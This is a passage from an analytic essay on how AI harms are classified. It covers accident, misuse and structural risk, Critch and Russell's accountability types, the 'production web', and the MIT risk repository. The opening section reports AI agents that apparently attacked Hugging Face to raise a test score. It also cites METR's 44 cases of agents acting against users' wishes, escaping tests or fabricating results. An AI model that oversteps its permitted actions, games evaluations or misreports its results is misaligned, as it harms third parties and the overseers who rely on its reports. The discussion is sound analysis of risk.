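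If METR is right, the attack on Hugging Face was deliberate but was a means to another goal. That would put the company in the same position as the beekeeper whose field the apple-growing machine could use. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued on theoretical grounds that this could happen, and the attack is a real, though much smaller, example.

It also shows why "harm without hostility" can be a misleadingly mild phrase. The firm had to defend itself much as it would have against a criminal, even though the attackers were after a better test score. The motive does affect what might prevent another attack. Agents trying to raise a score have no reason to attack anyone if the attack can't raise it, whereas someone who hated the company would look for another way to hurt it.

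METR inferred the motive largely from the agents' recorded reasoning and messages. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model's words do not prove what drives it. But the agents' conduct over several days also suggested this motive, which makes the evidence stronger than a villainous answer to a single question. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

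Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the company's safeguards were good enough. So METR's finding about the agents' motive doesn't show how much people are to blame. Carrico, who attributes the supposed indifference of machines to those who build and fund them, could accept the finding and still ask what OpenAI had done to prevent the attack.

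The incident was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from their tests or made up results. An agent that makes up a result can harm whoever relies on it without any ill will. We can't tell much from these cases about how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many tasks went as intended. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases more deeply.

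### Accident, misuse and structure

People who classify the risks of AI have long divided them into accidents and misuse. Misuse occurs when someone uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses harms that arise from the situation people are in, and they added a third category, structural risk, to cover them.

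Their main historical example is the First World War. According to one well-known interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence by making hidden missiles easier to find. A government that feared losing its missiles might fire first, starting a war that might not involve any AI weapons.

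What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

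Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate misuse and accidents from structural risks by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A less malicious user can prevent misuse and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but a structural risk would be about the same whatever any one person did. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Their description of structural risk is close to the definition of harm with no author, and it fits the thirty-one farms well.

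Robodebt fits none of the three categories neatly. The software worked as designed, so the case was not an accident in this sense. Officials used it unlawfully, but without clear malice. The pressure to find savings was structural, yet one person with enough authority could have resisted it.

These categories seem to leave no place for negligence. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant suggests that harms people cause negligently fall between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, points out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. If others hear the word the same way, a department responsible for a scheme like Robodebt would have a good reason to call the harm "structural".

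*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the structural category as overlapping with the other two. That seems sensible, because the Uber engineers were under pressure and also switched off the brake. Investigators who call a harm structural should ask about the pressure without excusing the people who gave in to it.

### Sorting risks by whose act it was

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort AI harms to society by accountability. They start with a large harm that AI has brought about and ask a series of questions about its creators. Was there a unified group mainly accountable for the technology? Did the group expect a major effect on society? Did it expect a substantial risk? Did it intend harm? If so, was it acting for a state? The answers lead to six types:

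| Type | The creators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash the market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect on society | A free advice chatbot spreads widely, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns to make people distrust one another |
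| 4. Willful indifference | They expected harm and allowed it for the sake of another goal | A company keeps a profitable system that causes trouble among its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | They intended harm and were not acting for a state | Terrorists build an AI weapon |
| 6. State weaponization | They intended harm and were acting for a state | A government uses AI in a war |

The trading example is a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which programs from several companies erased more than a trillion dollars from the value of the American stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell invented the stories they use as examples of the second, third and fourth types.

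If the beekeeper's neighbor had built an AI to poison her hives, he would belong under type 5. The orchard owner would belong under type 4 and the farms under type 1. Robodebt is harder to place. For the officials who misread the law, it was worse than expected, but for those who had read the legal advice, it looks like willful indifference. By 2017 it would be hard to call it anything else. The classification depends on whose expectations count and when, and people in one large organization can expect quite different things. Although a government ran the scheme, it does not belong under type 6, which requires an intention to harm.

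If the Hugging Face attack had done wide enough damage to count, it would probably come under "bigger than expected", where Critch and Russell also put leaks from laboratories. The agents' own motive would make no difference, since all the classification questions are about the people who made them. There is therefore no type for a machine that is indifferent to people, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. The harm it did would be classified under a type that describes its makers, an approach Carrico would presumably approve of.

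*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper about ways everyone might die, notes that Critch and Russell's scheme does not classify catastrophes by how many people help cause them. That number matters for prevention, because a plan that needs five hundred willing helpers is easier to stop than one that needs a single helper.

### The production web

Critch and Russell's longest story about diffuse responsibility resembles gradual disempowerment. Companies adopt software that helps managers, then does most of their work, and eventually replaces nearly everyone. Firms that keep people fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

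For years, goods become cheaper, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Then the companies no longer have to please people to keep producing. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't safely shut them down. In the end, farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run short.

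In the story's good years, people have lost much of their role but, on average, live better than before. Critch and Russell place the harm later, when the companies use up what people need to survive. They treat the loss of control as the reason people can't save themselves, which makes it an instrumental harm. Pettit would probably say that people were wronged as soon as they lived at the companies' mercy, but the story isn't meant to test that.

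Critch and Russell's preferred remedy also fits an instrumental harm. They want an institution that monitors the combined effects of algorithms on the world and checks whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. They compare algorithms with food. A little lead in one meal does no noticeable damage, but small amounts over many meals can slowly harm a person's mind, and she can't detect them herself, so regulators test food without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

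The scheme is exhaustive because every answer to every question leads to some type. But Critch and Russell point out that sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, and useless. In their view, a classification is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

Their scheme also cannot be used to decide whether lost centrality is a harm, because it starts from the premise that AI has already done harm on a large scale, and its questions only establish how. A person who thinks that losing first rank is terrible could classify it as type 1, since many companies and researchers would have brought it about together, while someone who thinks it harmless would have no reason to start on the questions.

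### Where lost centrality appears

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a project based at MIT, collects risks from many existing frameworks, including Critch and Russell's. It codes the cause of each risk by entity (person or AI), intent, and timing (before or after the system goes into use). It counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that standard the neighbor and the orchard owner both act intentionally, because both expect the bees to die. Readers therefore can't use the intent code alone to count how many of the listed risks involve malice.

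The repository also sorts risks by subject, and two of its categories are closely related to the loss of human centrality. One is the loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people handing important decisions to machines and so losing their role in making them. The other is the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. If machines write songs and software cheaply, people may earn less from such work and be less admired for their skill.

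The second category combines lost income and lost admiration, which the all-else-equal test would separate. A songwriter who stops earning royalties has lost income. If she keeps her royalties but listeners are no longer impressed that a person wrote the song, she has lost admiration, as Lee Sedol said Go players had. Even the loss of admiration is a change in how people treat her work. It could happen while human songwriters were still the best, if listeners wrongly believed that machines were better. Listeners could also keep admiring her after machines overtook her, as people largely have with chess champions.

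The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last group includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. These concerns are again about income and role, and neither effect requires machines to be better than people at everything. For example, a mediocre chatbot can weaken the judgment of someone who relies on it enough.

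Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of AI, comes closest to treating the loss of human centrality as a separate category of risk. He has proposed an "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living, alongside the risk that everyone dies and the risk of suffering so bad that people would rather be dead. Machines might do every job and be more creative than people, who could then struggle to see what they had left to contribute. This can happen to people who are safe and well fed, so his category separates the loss of centrality from most of the harms that usually accompany it.

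But Yampolskiy describes a loss of meaning, and people can lose either meaning or centrality without losing the other. Plenty of people felt that their lives had no meaning when humans were the cleverest minds known, while a man whose sister wants him to sing at her wedding has something to contribute however well machines sing. Having nothing to contribute is also closer to losing a role than to losing first rank. If people in Yampolskiy's future are miserable about it, the harm includes distress. If they are cheerful, the question is whether a contented life can be worse for lacking a serious purpose, which philosophers disagreed about before anyone listed it as a risk.

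These schemes often list the loss of the human role and sometimes include a loss of esteem or meaning, but they have no separate heading for losing first rank. Critch and Russell's standard may explain why. Suppose a government added "humans are no longer the most capable minds" to its risk register and told an official to deal with it. She could propose slowing AI down, but her colleagues would already be considering that because of jobs and safety. She could fund contests and research posts reserved for people, but these would mainly protect roles and incomes. Apart from a permanent ban on machines that surpass people, it is hard to think of anything she could do about rank that isn't already someone else's job.

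### What a place on a list can prove

When a danger appears on a list of AI risks, this often means only that somebody thought it worth mentioning. The listing is useful to anyone deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't show that the harm has happened, is likely to happen, or would be bad in itself.

Lists that name the same risk are not always independent of one another. Three consecutive entries among the repository's sources have the same first author, Weidinger, at Google DeepMind. Three reports by overlapping teams support a warning less strongly than three reports by teams working independently. And because the repository collects what other people have written, a popular worry will appear in it often whether or not there is good evidence for it.

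A loss's absence from a list of AI risks also proves little. A home insurance policy leaves out the sentimental value of a grandmother's letters because the insurer can't price it. People mostly compile these lists for governments and companies that want to know what to prevent, so they would probably leave out a loss that nobody could measure, prevent or compensate, even if it were real.

Incident records have a similar gap. Australians learned the size of Robodebt because it left bills, bank statements, court cases and grieving families. A harm in its own right need not have such consequences. It might have no date and lead to no complaint, so investigators could review every recorded incident without finding one.
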